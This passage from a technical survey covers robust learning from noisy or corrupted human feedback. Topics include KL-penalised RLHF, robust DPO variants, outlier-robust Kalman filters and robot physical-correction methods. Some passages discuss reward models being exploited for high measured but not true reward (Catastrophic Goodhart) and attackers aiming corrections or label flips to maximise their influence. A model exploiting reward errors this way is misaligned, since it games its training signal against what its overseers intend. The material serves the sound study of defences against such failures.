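Losey and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which the robot considered only two weights, 0 and 1, and began with a 10% probability on 1, the correct weight. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumed, this robot lost slightly less reward than one using the basic update (0.55 against 0.62 on a normalised scale). But having only two candidates makes the task much easier, and if the correct weight had been 3, the robot could not have learned it.

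### Staying close to a reference model

Engineers who train a language model on a reward model usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model they started with. The training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to each output. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's outputs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best solution is

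π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the reward of output x. This is Bayes' rule again, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the likelihood.

Suppose the reference model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, and the second answer's reward is higher by 2. With a penalty weight of β = 2, the probability of the second answer rises to 23%. With β = 1 it rises to 45%, and with β = 0.5 to 86%. Without a penalty, training would put all the probability on the answer with the highest reward, so a small error in the rewards could determine which answer that is. With any penalty, an answer the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

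The penalty acts later than the prior over θ, after bad feedback has already entered the reward model, so it only limits how far the language model follows the wrong rewards. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, penalties increased the measured reward for the same distance but not the true reward.

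Like the bell-curve prior, the penalty scales the effect of an error without bounding it. If the reward of an answer is too high by δ, the odds of that answer are too high by a factor of e^(δ/β), and δ can be any size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model, while being no more useful than before.

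Suppose that one output in a million has a reward that is 1,000 too high. If the trained model produces such outputs 1% of the time, its average reward rises by about 10, while the divergence is about 0.08. If the rewards instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 50.

The penalty works much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the output's true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty then makes the model more and more useful, provided that usefulness has no upper limit. They also examined two open reward models and found rewards mostly consistent with light tails. In the larger model, a search for unusually high-scoring text did not find an exploit that required little divergence. Producing the search's best text 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13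 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. But errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality, so the theorem may not apply. A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, for the same reason that a bounded pull made the prior effective for the median.

### A strong prior in the wrong place

A strong prior also resists correct feedback, which does the most harm when the designer was confident and wrong. In Losey and O'Malley's second simulation, the prior variance was low for the weight that was already nearly right and high for the one that was wrong. Suppose instead that the table weight started at 0 with a variance of only 0.01, and the correct value was −1. In the one-weight filter with N = 1 and no drift, twenty correct observations would move the weight only to −0.17, compared with −0.95 if the variance were 1. With the lower variance, the user would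 probably conclude well before the twentieth push that the arm doesn't learn.

For language models, the prior is often wrong about the behaviour that people are trying to correct. Korbak and colleagues point out that pretrained models reproduce offensive and biased text from their training data, and that one purpose of the feedback is to remove it. If the reference model gives a harmful answer 99% of the time and the engineers want to reduce this to 1%, the harmless answer's reward must exceed the harmful answer's by about 9.2β. A larger β helps preserve the model's good behaviour when feedback is bad, but it also makes harmful behaviour like this harder to correct when feedback is good.

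A designer can choose the strength of a prior by measuring how much people differ. If the right laptop weight varies between users with a standard deviation of 0.5, and single corrections are off by 1.5, the prior should be worth (1.5/0.5)² = 9 observations. Features on which nearly everyone agrees, such as keeping a full cup upright, can have a much stronger prior than matters of taste. Even a well-measured prior is centred on the typical user, so users far from that centre have the most to correct. If someone's right weight is 1.5 away from the centre, three perfect corrections move the arm's learned weight only a quarter of the way there.

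## Giving less weight to corrections that fit badly

A strong prior slows the response to every correction, right or wrong. A learner can be more selective if it predicts each correction before it arrives. It then measures the misfit between the prediction and what the person did, and multiplies the update by a number w between 0 and 1 that falls as the misfit grows. For the fixed-step rule, the prediction is the current estimate θ and the misfit is the residual r = y − θ, so the update becomes

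θ ← θ + η·w(r)·r

The product w(r)·r is the correction's pull. Clipping is a special case with w = min(1, B/|r|). Once the residual exceeds B, this w shrinks exactly as fast as the residual grows, so the pull stays at B. If w falls faster than that, the pull itself shrinks. The correction's influence is then redescending, which means that it falls back to zero as the correction conflicts more strongly with the current estimate. A smooth multiplier that does this is

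w(r) = 1/(1 + r²/c²)

where c is a threshold the designer chooses. A cruder one is 1 up to some threshold and 0 beyond it. The table shows the pull under each rule.

| Residual | No safeguard | Clipped at 1 | Smooth multiplier, c = 2 | Cut-off at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.38 | 0 |
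| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.04 | 0 |

With the smooth multiplier, Hampel's first nine sleep measurements give an estimate of 1.25. Adding the tenth correctly, as 4.6, raises the estimate to 1.37. Entering it as 46, with the decimal point misplaced, raises the estimate only to 1.26, and entering it as −46 lowers it to 1.24. Under Huber's loss, both wrong entries had the maximum influence on the estimate.

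Under a redescending rule, the most harmful correction is a moderate one. With c = 2, a correction with a residual of 2 moves the objective as far as the clipped rule ever allows, and an attacker who knows c can aim for that residual every time. A redescending rule therefore helps more against shoves and typing errors than against attacks.

The learner's starting point also matters more. Suppose half the people want a laptop weight of 0.5 and the other half want 5.5. The mean is 3, but with c = 2 the learner settles at either 1.5 or 4.5, depending on where it started, because each group's corrections look like outliers from a position near the other group. A learner that starts with high confidence in a wrong objective can also give little weight to accurate corrections.

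For the robot arm, the planned path is a prediction of what the person wants, so the length of the feature difference, ‖ΔΦ‖, can serve as the misfit. (A robot can also judge misfit by checking whether any plausible objective would explain the push.) With c = 3, the accidental shove lowers the laptop weight by 0.05, compared with 0.29 when the designer clips updates at length 3 and 1.5 with no safeguard. Ordinary corrections also have less effect, so a correction of (2, 0) raises the weight by 0.14 instead of 0.2.

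### A Kalman filter that checks the fit

The Kalman filter that Losey and O'Malley used for corrections becomes more certain after both a shove and a careful push. In *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024) change this with the weighted observation likelihood filter, which raises the likelihood of each measurement to the power w before applying Bayes' rule. Setting w = 1 gives the usual rule, and at w = 0 the measurement has no effect.

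Let μ be the current estimate of the weights and Σ its covariance, already widened to allow for any drift since the last measurement. The matrix H turns weights into a predicted measurement, and R is the covariance of the measurement error. When a measurement y arrives, the filter computes

ŷ = Hμ

w = 1/(1 + ‖y − ŷ‖²/c²)

Σ_new = (Σ⁻¹ + w·HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹

K = w·Σ_new·HᵀR⁻¹

μ_new = μ + K(y − ŷ)

These are the ordinary equations with R replaced by R/w, so the filter treats a measurement that fits badly as a noisy one. In the earlier one-weight case, with variance P, drift M and error variance N, the gain becomes

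K = (P + M)/(P + M + N/w)

Duran-Martin and colleagues also describe a version that measures the misfit relative to the usual error, and another that sets w to zero beyond a threshold. The table uses the smooth version with the misfit in units of the usual error, and sets P = 1, M = 0, N = 9 and c = 2, so the usual error is 3.

| Misfit | Change in the estimate, ordinary filter | Change, weighted filter | Variance afterwards, ordinary | Variance afterwards, weighted |
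|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.996 |
| 300 | 30 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

No measurement can move this weighted estimate by more than 0.32. The variance hardly falls after an outlying measurement, so the next good correction still moves the estimate by a full-sized step.

### The posterior influence function

A Bayesian learner has an uncertainty as well as an estimate, and a bad correction can distort both. The posterior influence function covers both effects. It compares what the learner believes after a corrupted measurement yᶜ with what it would have believed after the genuine one, y:

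PIF(yᶜ) = KL( p(θ | yᶜ, earlier data), p(θ | y, earlier data) )

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Duran-Martin and colleagues call the learner outlier-robust if the function stays below some finite limit for every possible yᶜ.

The ordinary filter fails this test. Duran-Martin (2025), in *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, derives its influence function explicitly:

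PIF(yᶜ) = ½ [K(y − yᶜ)]ᵀ Σ_new⁻¹ [K(y − yᶜ)]

The covariance doesn't depend on which measurement arrives, so only the estimates differ, and the divergence grows with the square of the error. In the example, if the genuine correction would have matched the prediction exactly, replacing it with one that misses by 30 gives a divergence of 5, and replacing it with one that misses by 300 gives a divergence of 500.

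For the weighted filter, the theorem bounds the influence whenever w and w·‖y‖ are both bounded. Bounding w stops the filter from becoming arbitrarily certain, and bounding w·‖y‖ stops the estimate from moving arbitrarily far. All three proposed multipliers meet both conditions. In the example, the divergence peaks at about 0.06 and then falls to about 0.003 for very large errors. It doesn't reach zero because the learner has still lost the genuine correction that the bad one replaced.

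The theorem guarantees bounded influence but not redescending influence, because the multiplier that corresponds to clipping also meets both conditions. It applies to one corrupted measurement at a time and takes that measurement's features as given.

### Accuracy and cost of the weighted filter

Duran-Martin and colleagues simulated an object moving across a plane, with 500 runs of 1,000 steps. In one version, the position measurements had heavy-tailed errors. In the other, 5% of the measurements were centred on twice the true position, as a software bug might cause. The weighted filters tracked the object well in both versions. A competing method designed to detect and reject outliers worked only in the second, and one that estimates the noise level worked in neither. However, the weighted filter with a hard cut-off had a long tail of large errors in the second version, so the smooth multiplier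 seems safer.

The weighted filters took about as long to run as the ordinary one. The two competing methods were 1.2 to 5.3 times slower because they repeat their calculations several times for each measurement.

The researchers also replaced a tenth of the target values in standard datasets with random numbers between −50 and 50, then trained small neural networks on the data one example at a time. Only the weighted filters were both faster and more accurate than online gradient descent. In a third experiment, on a simulated atmosphere with 100 variables, a clipped filter with a well-chosen threshold did almost as well as a weighted one, but it was more sensitive to the choice of threshold because every outlier still produced an update of the clipped size.

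These thresholds came from tuning on the first run of each experiment. In the tracking simulation, this involved comparing the estimates with the object's true position. A robot's designer can't make the same comparison because they have no record of a person's true weights. The filter also requires the designer to know the usual size of the errors, and it has no protection against sudden jumps in the quantity it tracks, such as when a person changes their mind.

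### Why flipped labels pull so hard

Unlike these filters, standard preference learning gives the most weight to the choices that fit worst, because of its surprise factor, 1 − P.

The same factor appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO defines an answer's reward as β·log(π/π₀), where π and π₀ are the probabilities the trained model and the reference model assign to the answer. The margin is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, and training minimises −log σ(margin).

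In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) derive the influence of flipped labels on DPO and four variants. In each case, the influence is proportional to the gradient that the flipped label produces. They assume that the part of the gradient that depends on the text is bounded, so how the influence behaves as the margin falls towards minus infinity depends on the factor that multiplies that part.

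For DPO, the factor approaches 1 as a comparison fits worse. Two variants adjust the loss for an assumed share of flipped labels. If that share is 10%, the factor approaches 0.9 in cDPO, which smooths the labels, and about 1.13 in rDPO, which corrects the average loss. Both make the same adjustment to every comparison, so they cannot exclude a particular one. They limit a comparison's influence but don't reduce it toward zero as the fit worsens. Another variant, IPO, uses squared error, which leaves the influence unbounded.

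Fujisawa and colleagues classify the fourth variant, Dr. DPO, as bounded but not redescending, which would mean that none of the existing methods they examined redescends. That classification is doubtful. Dr. DPO's loss is −β′ log E[σ(margin)^(1/β′)], where E is the average over comparisons and β′ is a setting. Differentiating it gives each comparison an extra factor proportional to σ(margin)^(1/β′), which falls to zero when the model strongly contradicts the label.

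### Hölder-DPO

Ordinary DPO can be seen as fitting the model to the data by minimising a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is very sensitive to contaminated data. Fujisawa and colleagues replace it with a Hölder divergence, a family of measures that includes less sensitive ones. In the influence function of the resulting method, Hölder-DPO, the DPO gradient is multiplied by

σ(margin)^γ

This is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, raised to a power γ that the designer sets.

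Suppose the model gives a 98.2% chance to the better of two answers, but someone selects the other by mistake. The margin for the recorded label is −4, and σ(−4) is about 0.018. DPO scales this label's gradient by 0.982. With γ = 2, Hölder-DPO multiplies that factor by 0.018² ≈ 0.00032, so the mistaken label has about one three-thousandth of the influence it has under DPO.

| Margin of the recorded choice | Factor under DPO | Factor under Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
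|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.092 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.013 |
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.0003 |

Under DPO, the flipped label at −4 has about 55 times as much influence as the correct label on the same pair would. Hölder-DPO reverses this ratio and gives the most influence to comparisons on which the model is unsure.

Fujisawa and colleagues train with a rough approximation of their loss, because the exact loss contains an integral they cannot compute. Differentiating the approximation gives an extra factor of 1 − P. As a result, with γ = 2, a flipped label and a correct one on the same easy pair produce gradients of equal size, though both are very small. The influence still redescends, but correct labels have less of an advantage over flipped ones than the theorem suggests.

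### Experiments and mislabelled data

In the first experiment, GPT2-large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with a sentiment classifier supplying the correct labels. The researchers flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels. Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward at every level, and its reward fell only slightly as more labels were flipped. They also trained models on a dataset of multilingual conversations with 40% of the labels flipped, then had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the dataset's own preferred answers. GPT-4 preferred an 8-billion-parameter model's answers 63% of the time after Hölder-DPO, 61% after Dr. DPO and 58% after DPO.

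Hölder-DPO can also estimate how many labels are wrong. If flipped labels have almost no influence, the fitted model matches only the clean share of the data, and the method can calculate the size of that share from the fit. It then flags that many comparisons, starting with those to which the model gives the lowest probability. In the film-review experiment with 40% of labels flipped, it estimated 24% with γ = 2, and 93% of the labels it flagged had been flipped. With γ = 6, the estimate was 41%, but only 83% of the flags were correct.

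The method estimated that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's public HH dataset of conversations with an AI assistant were wrong. In many of the flagged comparisons, the user asked for information that the assistant should have refused to give, and both answers gave it. People ranked such pairs inconsistently, so "mislabelled" may be the wrong word when neither answer is acceptable. Removing the flagged comparisons still improved the results of every training method the researchers tried. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned data even outperformed Hölder-DPO on the original data.

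All of this depends on the assumption that flipped labels would have very low probability under a model of people's true preferences. Formally, the average of σ(margin)^γ over the flipped labels must be close to zero under that model. When γ = 2, a flip at a margin of −4 contributes 0.0003 to this average, but a flip between two equally good answers contributes 0.25. The film-review experiment made the assumption easier to satisfy, because the researchers removed pairs with nearly equal rewards before flipping any labels. In real data, mistakes are probably most common on close pairs, where the method is least able to detect them.

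Fujisawa and colleagues also acknowledge that their method treats the majority's opinion as the truth and a minority's as noise. They consider this reasonable for tasks such as reducing toxic language, but inappropriate when people legitimately disagree. The same problem would affect the users described earlier who care unusually strongly about laptops, because their sincere corrections look like outliers.

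### A separate error term for each label

An earlier method, R³M, gives every comparison its own error term. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, model the probability of the recorded choice in comparison i as

σ(marginᵢ + δᵢ)

A large positive δᵢ explains away a label that contradicts the model. To stop the learner from explaining away everything, they charge a penalty of λ|δᵢ|, which keeps most error terms at exactly zero. For a given margin, the best error term is

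δᵢ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − marginᵢ, 0}

With λ = 0.8, a flipped label with a margin of −4 gets an error term of 2.6, which raises its effective margin to −1.4 and lowers its surprise factor from 0.98 to 0.8. Every label with a positive error term has a surprise factor of exactly λ, so R³M in effect clips surprise at λ. A label to which the model gives almost no probability has the same pull as one that is merely unlikely, so the influence doesn't redescend toward zero. A smaller λ limits the pull of flipped labels more tightly but also reduces the pull of honest choices. With λ = 0.3, this reduction applies to every choice to which the model gives less than a 70% probability.

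Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of the learned rewards. The bound includes a term proportional to s/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels and n is the number of comparisons. This term approaches zero as the dataset grows only if s grows more slowly than n. For example, it shrinks if the number of corrupted labels rises from 100 in 10,000 comparisons to 1,000 in a million, but not if the corrupted share stays at 10%.

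However, the theorem gives little information about the benefit of the error terms, because its penalty is set so high that an error term of size δ adds a penalty of δ while improving the log-probability of the label by less than δ. The best error term is then always zero, and R³M reduces to the ordinary fit.

The experiments, which use a tuned penalty, are better evidence. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots with three kinds of labelling error, each at three levels. R³M beat the standard method in 26 of the 27 combinations, although the two methods' results often overlapped across runs. Both methods did badly when errors affected the clearest comparisons at the highest rate. The simulated HalfCheetah earned 21% of the reward it could have earned with the true reward function under R³M, and 9% under the standard method.

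With Llama-2 7B, adding the error terms to DPO raised the win rate against the starting model from 60% to 64% in dialogue and from 58% to 62% in summarisation. In dialogue, the method gave a nonzero error term to only 1.2% of the labels, whereas Hölder-DPO estimated that 25% of the labels in the same HH dataset were wrong. Both label figures depend heavily on the method and its settings, so neither is a measured error rate.

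### Reliability-weighted DPO

A weight can also go beyond ignoring a label and reverse it. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published in October, give each comparison a reliability w between 0 and 1. If P is the model's probability for the recorded choice, they replace it with

w·P + (1 − w)(1 − P)

At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At w = ½ the comparison has no effect, and at w = 0 the learner treats the opposite choice as the true one.

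Training starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating each comparison's reliability, w, and refitting the model. A penalty keeps w at 1 for comparisons that agree with the model or contradict it only mildly, and w falls for stronger contradictions. The penalty levels off as w shrinks, so w can eventually reach zero. The method divides the margins by their typical spread, because otherwise the model's growing confidence would lower the reliability of more and more labels. With one of the paper's settings, a comparison whose scaled margin stays at −4 would have reliabilities of 0.64, 0.53, 0.46, 0.38, 0.26 and then 0 in successive rounds.

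Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can detect. Suppose the learner knows the true margin d, and a label is equally likely to be correct or flipped. The best possible test still errs with probability

1/(1 + e^|d|)

The method would misjudge about 12% of comparisons at a margin of 2 and 1.8% at a margin of 4, or about 180 out of 10,000. Identifying every flipped label requires margins that grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, about 9 for 10,000. Asking a second person about doubtful pairs would add information that can't be obtained by reweighting the existing labels.

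Luo and colleagues' main guarantee, unlike R³M's theorem, allows a constant share of labels to be flipped. As the data grow and preferences become more clear-cut, the method recovers the direction of the true weights and identifies the flipped labels whose margins are large enough. This requires the initial DPO fit to point in nearly the right direction, and a minority of flips tied to a particular feature can prevent that. The guarantee also assumes fixed features and doesn't cover the settings they used for their language model.

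In simulations where only labels on clear-cut comparisons were flipped, the method flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. A fit with error terms like R³M's flagged 99% of the flipped labels but also 35% of the correct ones. When flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, all the methods did poorly. The angle between the learned and true weights averaged 0.59 radians for DPO and 0.57 for the new method, compared with 0.15 for a fit to correct labels. Weighting labels individually therefore does little to correct errors that share a cause. Deliberate flips are even harder to handle, and defences against them usually discard a fixed share of the data.

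The language-model results are strong but difficult to interpret. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 comparisons and used a separate reward model to judge it against a model trained with DPO on unflipped labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO won 35% of these matchups, the new method won 55%, and PLC-DPO, another recent method, won 54%. But the new method detected only about 30% of the flips, and at least half of its flags were wrong. It also won 53% when the researchers flipped no labels, so some of its advantage must come from something other than finding the flips they introduced.

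Because the flags were so unreliable, Luo and colleagues chose settings that reduced the influence of suspect labels without reversing them. This caution matters even more for a robot that learns from one person. If the robot ignores a sincere correction, the person can push again, but if it reverses the correction, each additional push moves the objective further from what the person wants.

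## Working out which part of a correction was intended

Weighting by misfit discounts a correction as a whole, but many corrections are partly right. Suppose someone wants a robot arm to carry a cup lower and pushes the arm towards the table. Lowering the hand of a seven-joint arm without also turning it is hard, so the push tilts the cup. The basic update changes the weight of every feature the push affected. The robot therefore learns to carry the cup lower, as intended, but also learns that keeping the cup upright matters less. Losey and colleagues call this second effect unintended learning.

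Suppose the two features are the cup's closeness to the table and how upright it is, and a push has a feature difference of ΔΦ = (3, −1). With α = 0.1, the table weight rises by 0.3 and the upright weight falls by 0.1. Clipping the feature difference to length 3 hardly changes this, because its length is only slightly more than 3 and clipping shrinks both components by the same proportion. If the person tilts the cup by the same small amount with every push, five pushes lower the upright weight by 0.5.

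### Updating one weight at a time

Losey and colleagues reduce unintended learning by assuming that a person means to change only one feature at any moment. To find that feature, the robot asks how its best path would change if it adjusted each weight slightly. Let Jᵢ be the resulting change in the path's features when weight i rises. Someone who wants to change feature i should push the arm so that ΔΦ points along Jᵢ, or in the opposite direction if they want less of the feature. The model is

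P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ e^|Jᵢ·ΔΦ|

so the robot picks the feature with the largest |Jᵢ·ΔΦ|.

Calculating Jᵢ takes too long while the arm is moving. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature, which leaves a simple rule:

1. Find the feature that the push changed most.
2. Set all the other entries of ΔΦ to zero.
3. Apply the basic update to what remains.

In the example, the table weight rises by 0.3 and the upright weight stays the same. The rule only makes sense if the features share a common scale. If the robot measured tilt in degrees and height in metres, it would nearly always conclude that the person wanted to change the tilt.

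One-at-a-time learning limits how many weights a push can change at each time step, but not how far the chosen weight can move. The accidental shove, (−15, 4), still lowers the laptop weight by 1.5, although it no longer affects the height weight. The robot also chooses which feature to update at every time step of contact, so a long push can change several weights.

The rule helped the simulated person whose pushes drift towards their own body. To test it on real people, Losey and colleagues asked 12 participants to correct a robot arm whose objective included path length, the cup's height and its orientation. In one task the arm carried the cup too high, so only the weight on height was wrong. In the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Everyone did both tasks with both learning rules. The researchers showed them the desired path beforehand and told them how each rule worked,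 but not how to push.

When both weights were wrong, one-at-a-time learning ended with weights closer to the right ones. When only the table weight was wrong, the arm kept the cup's orientation closer to the ideal, but its height ended up further from the ideal than under the basic update. This is probably because some pushes changed the tilt more than the height, so the rule kept the accidental change and discarded the intended one.

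In both tasks, the rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. However, their corrections did not take significantly less time or force. The rule also necessarily slows down anyone who deliberately changes two features with one push.

### Corrections that no known feature explains

One-at-a-time learning always picks one of the features the robot already has, even if the person cares about something else. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot's arm away from their body. If the robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push happens to lower the arm, the robot learns to stay close to the table.

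Their remedy relies on the assumption that people don't waste effort. Someone who wanted the arm lower would push it straight down, so a push that is mostly sideways probably had another purpose. The robot records the push u and looks for the smallest push, u*, that would have produced the same features. It then computes

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where k is the number of components in a push and λ is the cost of effort. This is the form in the longer journal version, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. A high β̂ means that the push was an efficient way to change the features the robot knows about.

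For example, suppose a push has a downward and a sideways component, only the downward one affects the robot's features, and λ = 1. A push of 1 downwards and 0.3 sideways has β̂ = 11, while one of 1 downwards and 3 sideways has β̂ = 0.11. Doubling the force of the first push reduces its β̂ to 2.8, so a hard push looks less deliberate than a gentle one in the same direction.

To interpret β̂, the robot compares it with values from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. Bayes' rule then gives a probability p that the push was relevant, meaning that the person wanted to change something the robot can represent. Written for rewards, the update is

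θ′ = θ + αGΔΦ, with G = p·e^(θ′·ΔΦ) / [p·e^(θ′·ΔΦ) + (1 − p)·n(ΔΦ)]

θ′ stands for the new weights. They appear on both sides of the equation, so the robot has to solve it numerically. The function n is a bell curve centered on zero that describes the feature changes an irrelevant push causes by accident. If p is 1, then G is 1 and the rule is the basic update. If p is 0, the weights don't change.

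G is never above 1, so the robot never learns more from a push than it would under the basic update. But the rule doesn't reliably protect against the shove. Large accidental changes are extremely improbable under the bell curve, so the formula treats a very large ΔΦ as evidence that the person meant it. If accidental changes have a standard deviation of about 2, the shove produces almost the full update even when p is only 5%.

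Bobu and colleagues first tested β̂ on recorded pushes. Twelve people each corrected a robot arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of its cup, while the arm followed a fixed path without learning. The researchers then computed β̂ from the recordings, varying which features the robot's model included, so the same push could be relevant in one run and irrelevant in another. β̂ was significantly higher for relevant pushes and close to zero for irrelevant ones. The irrelevant pushes still changed the features in the model considerably, so a robot using the basic update would have learned from them.

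In a second study, 12 people corrected a learning arm in four tasks. In two of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature that participants had to correct. In those tasks, the cautious method brought the arm's path significantly closer to the desired one than the basic update did, and participants noticed less unintended learning. In the other two tasks, where the robot had the right feature, the two methods performed about equally well. Caution therefore did not measurably worsen performance in this study, though participants had seen the desired path and knew what to correct.

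This may be a bigger problem for clumsy users. An inefficient push has a low β̂ whether the person wanted something the robot has no feature for or just pushed badly, so a robot that ignores such pushes may learn almost nothing from a very noisy person. The robot can also make the opposite error. Bobu and colleagues point out that the known features can sometimes explain an unrelated push fairly well, so the robot mistakes a missing feature for slight noise. This becomes more likely as the robot's set of possible objectives grows, and only many more corrections can reveal the mistake.

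Ignoring a push prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the person still doesn't get what they wanted. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a possible next step when people explain their corrections in words. A language model checks whether the robot's features cover what the person said, and proposes a new feature if they don't. The language model infers which features matter, but not how much.

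### StROL and its convergence condition

The two methods above decide which parts of a correction to keep. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, instead ask when an update brings the weights closer to the right ones, and then train a new update rule to do so more often. They treat learning as a dynamical system, in which the weights θ are the state and each correction moves them:

θ ← θ + αg

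For the basic update, g is ΔΦ. Let θ* be the right weights and e = θ* − θ the remaining error. After the update, the error is e − αg, and its squared length is

‖e − αg‖² = ‖e‖² − 2α e·g + α²‖g‖²

The error has therefore become smaller exactly when

α²‖g‖² − 2α e·g < 0

The condition has two parts. First, e·g must be positive, which means that the update has to point less than 90° away from the error. No step size can rescue an update that fails this test. Second, even an update in a good direction must not be too long. If φ is the angle between g and e, dividing the condition by α‖g‖ gives

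α‖g‖ < 2‖e‖ cos φ

With a single weight, this means a step may overshoot the right value, but by less than the original error. The limit also tightens as the robot gets closer to the right weights, so a correction that helps early on can do harm later.

The push that tilts the cup raises the table weight by 0.3 and lowers the upright weight by 0.1, which can reduce or increase the error. If the upright weight was already right and the table weight was 0.5 too low, the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.22, despite the unintended change to the upright weight. If the table weight was only 0.1 too low, the same push overshoots and raises the error from 0.1 to about 0.22. Halving the step size would instead have reduced it to about 0.07.

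A robot cannot check the condition while it works, because it doesn't know θ*. StROL therefore uses it in advance, in simulation. The new rule adds a correction term ĝ, computed by a small neural network, to the original update:

θ ← θ + α(g + ĝ)

To train the network, the computer repeatedly draws a true objective θ* from a prior over what people might want. It works out the push that would best teach θ*, adds random errors, and adjusts the network to make the left side of the condition as negative as possible. By the equation above, this minimizes the error that remains after each update. The network learns to move the weights towards whichever likely objective would best explain the push.

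Mehta and colleagues keep the correction term no longer than the original update, so that ‖ĝ‖ ≤ ‖g‖. The network can cancel an update, double it or turn it by up to 90°, but it can't reverse it. Without this limit, the network could keep the robot following the objectives in the prior whatever the person did. But the limit is relative to g, so a shove with a large ΔΦ can still cause a large update. In the worst case, one update could move the weights twice as far as the basic rule would.

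### Where StROL helps and where it doesn't

Mehta and colleagues compared StROL with the basic update, one-at-a-time learning and the relevance estimate in two simulations. In the first, a robot car drove ahead of 250 simulated human drivers, one after another, and had to infer whether each would change lanes. In the second, 100 simulated users each made five corrections to a robot arm that had to learn whether to approach or avoid a cup and a plate. For training, they assumed random errors of 10% of the largest possible action for drivers and 25% for arm users, with no consistent bias.

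The table gives average results from the code repository of VT-Collab, the researchers' laboratory. The numbers measure error in the weights for drivers and regret for arm users. Regret is the difference in reward between the best path and the learned one.

| Simulated people | Basic update | One at a time | Relevance estimate | StROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, as in training | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
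| Drivers, 50% noise and 50% bias | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Arm users, as in training | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| Arm users, 50% noise and 50% bias | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Arm users with unexpected preferences | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

StROL worked best when people behaved as the training had assumed. With very noisy and biased drivers, it was no better than the relevance estimate and not significantly better than the basic update. Its advantage was also no longer significant in either simulation when people's preferences didn't follow the prior. So most of its benefit seems to come from a roughly correct prior about what people want, and a wrong prior removes that benefit without making the robot perform much worse than it would with the other methods.

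The original update is an important part of the rule. When the researchers trained a network to replace the update entirely, the network did fairly well with drivers but had an average regret of 3.69 with arm users, far worse than any method in the table.

In a study with 12 people, participants taught a robot arm to carry a cup past a plate and a pitcher. Average regret was 4.90 with one-at-a-time learning, 2.42 with the relevance estimate and 1.03 with StROL. Participants spent 2.5, 2.2 and 1.4 seconds correcting the arm, respectively, and found StROL the most intuitive. Some participants gave up after a few corrections with the other two methods. The prior included two of the three tasks, which gave StROL an advantage on those. The averages combine all three tasks, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage would remain on tasks outside the prior.

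VT-Collab also simulated users of a robot arm who changed their minds, making two corrections for one task and then three for another. These users conveyed the change more efficiently with StROL than with the other methods. This is encouraging, since many safeguards slow the response to a change of mind. However, both tasks came from the prior, so the robot only had to switch between two objectives that were already likely under that prior.

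Another simulation by the laboratory suggests that StROL can work without an informative prior. The designers specified only that people's pushes had a consistent bias, and treated all preferences as equally likely. StROL still had lower regret than the other methods when the simulated users had this kind of bias and also made random errors.

### Using words, timing and other corrections

A push can be ambiguous even to a careful observer, so later methods look for further evidence of what the person meant. In *QuickLAP* (2025), Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues let people speak while they correct a robot. One language model identifies which features the person's words concern. Another suggests how much each of those weights should change, and how confident it is. For each feature i, the update is

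θᵢ ← θᵢ + vᵢ(sᵢΔΦᵢ + μᵢ)/(sᵢ + vᵢ)

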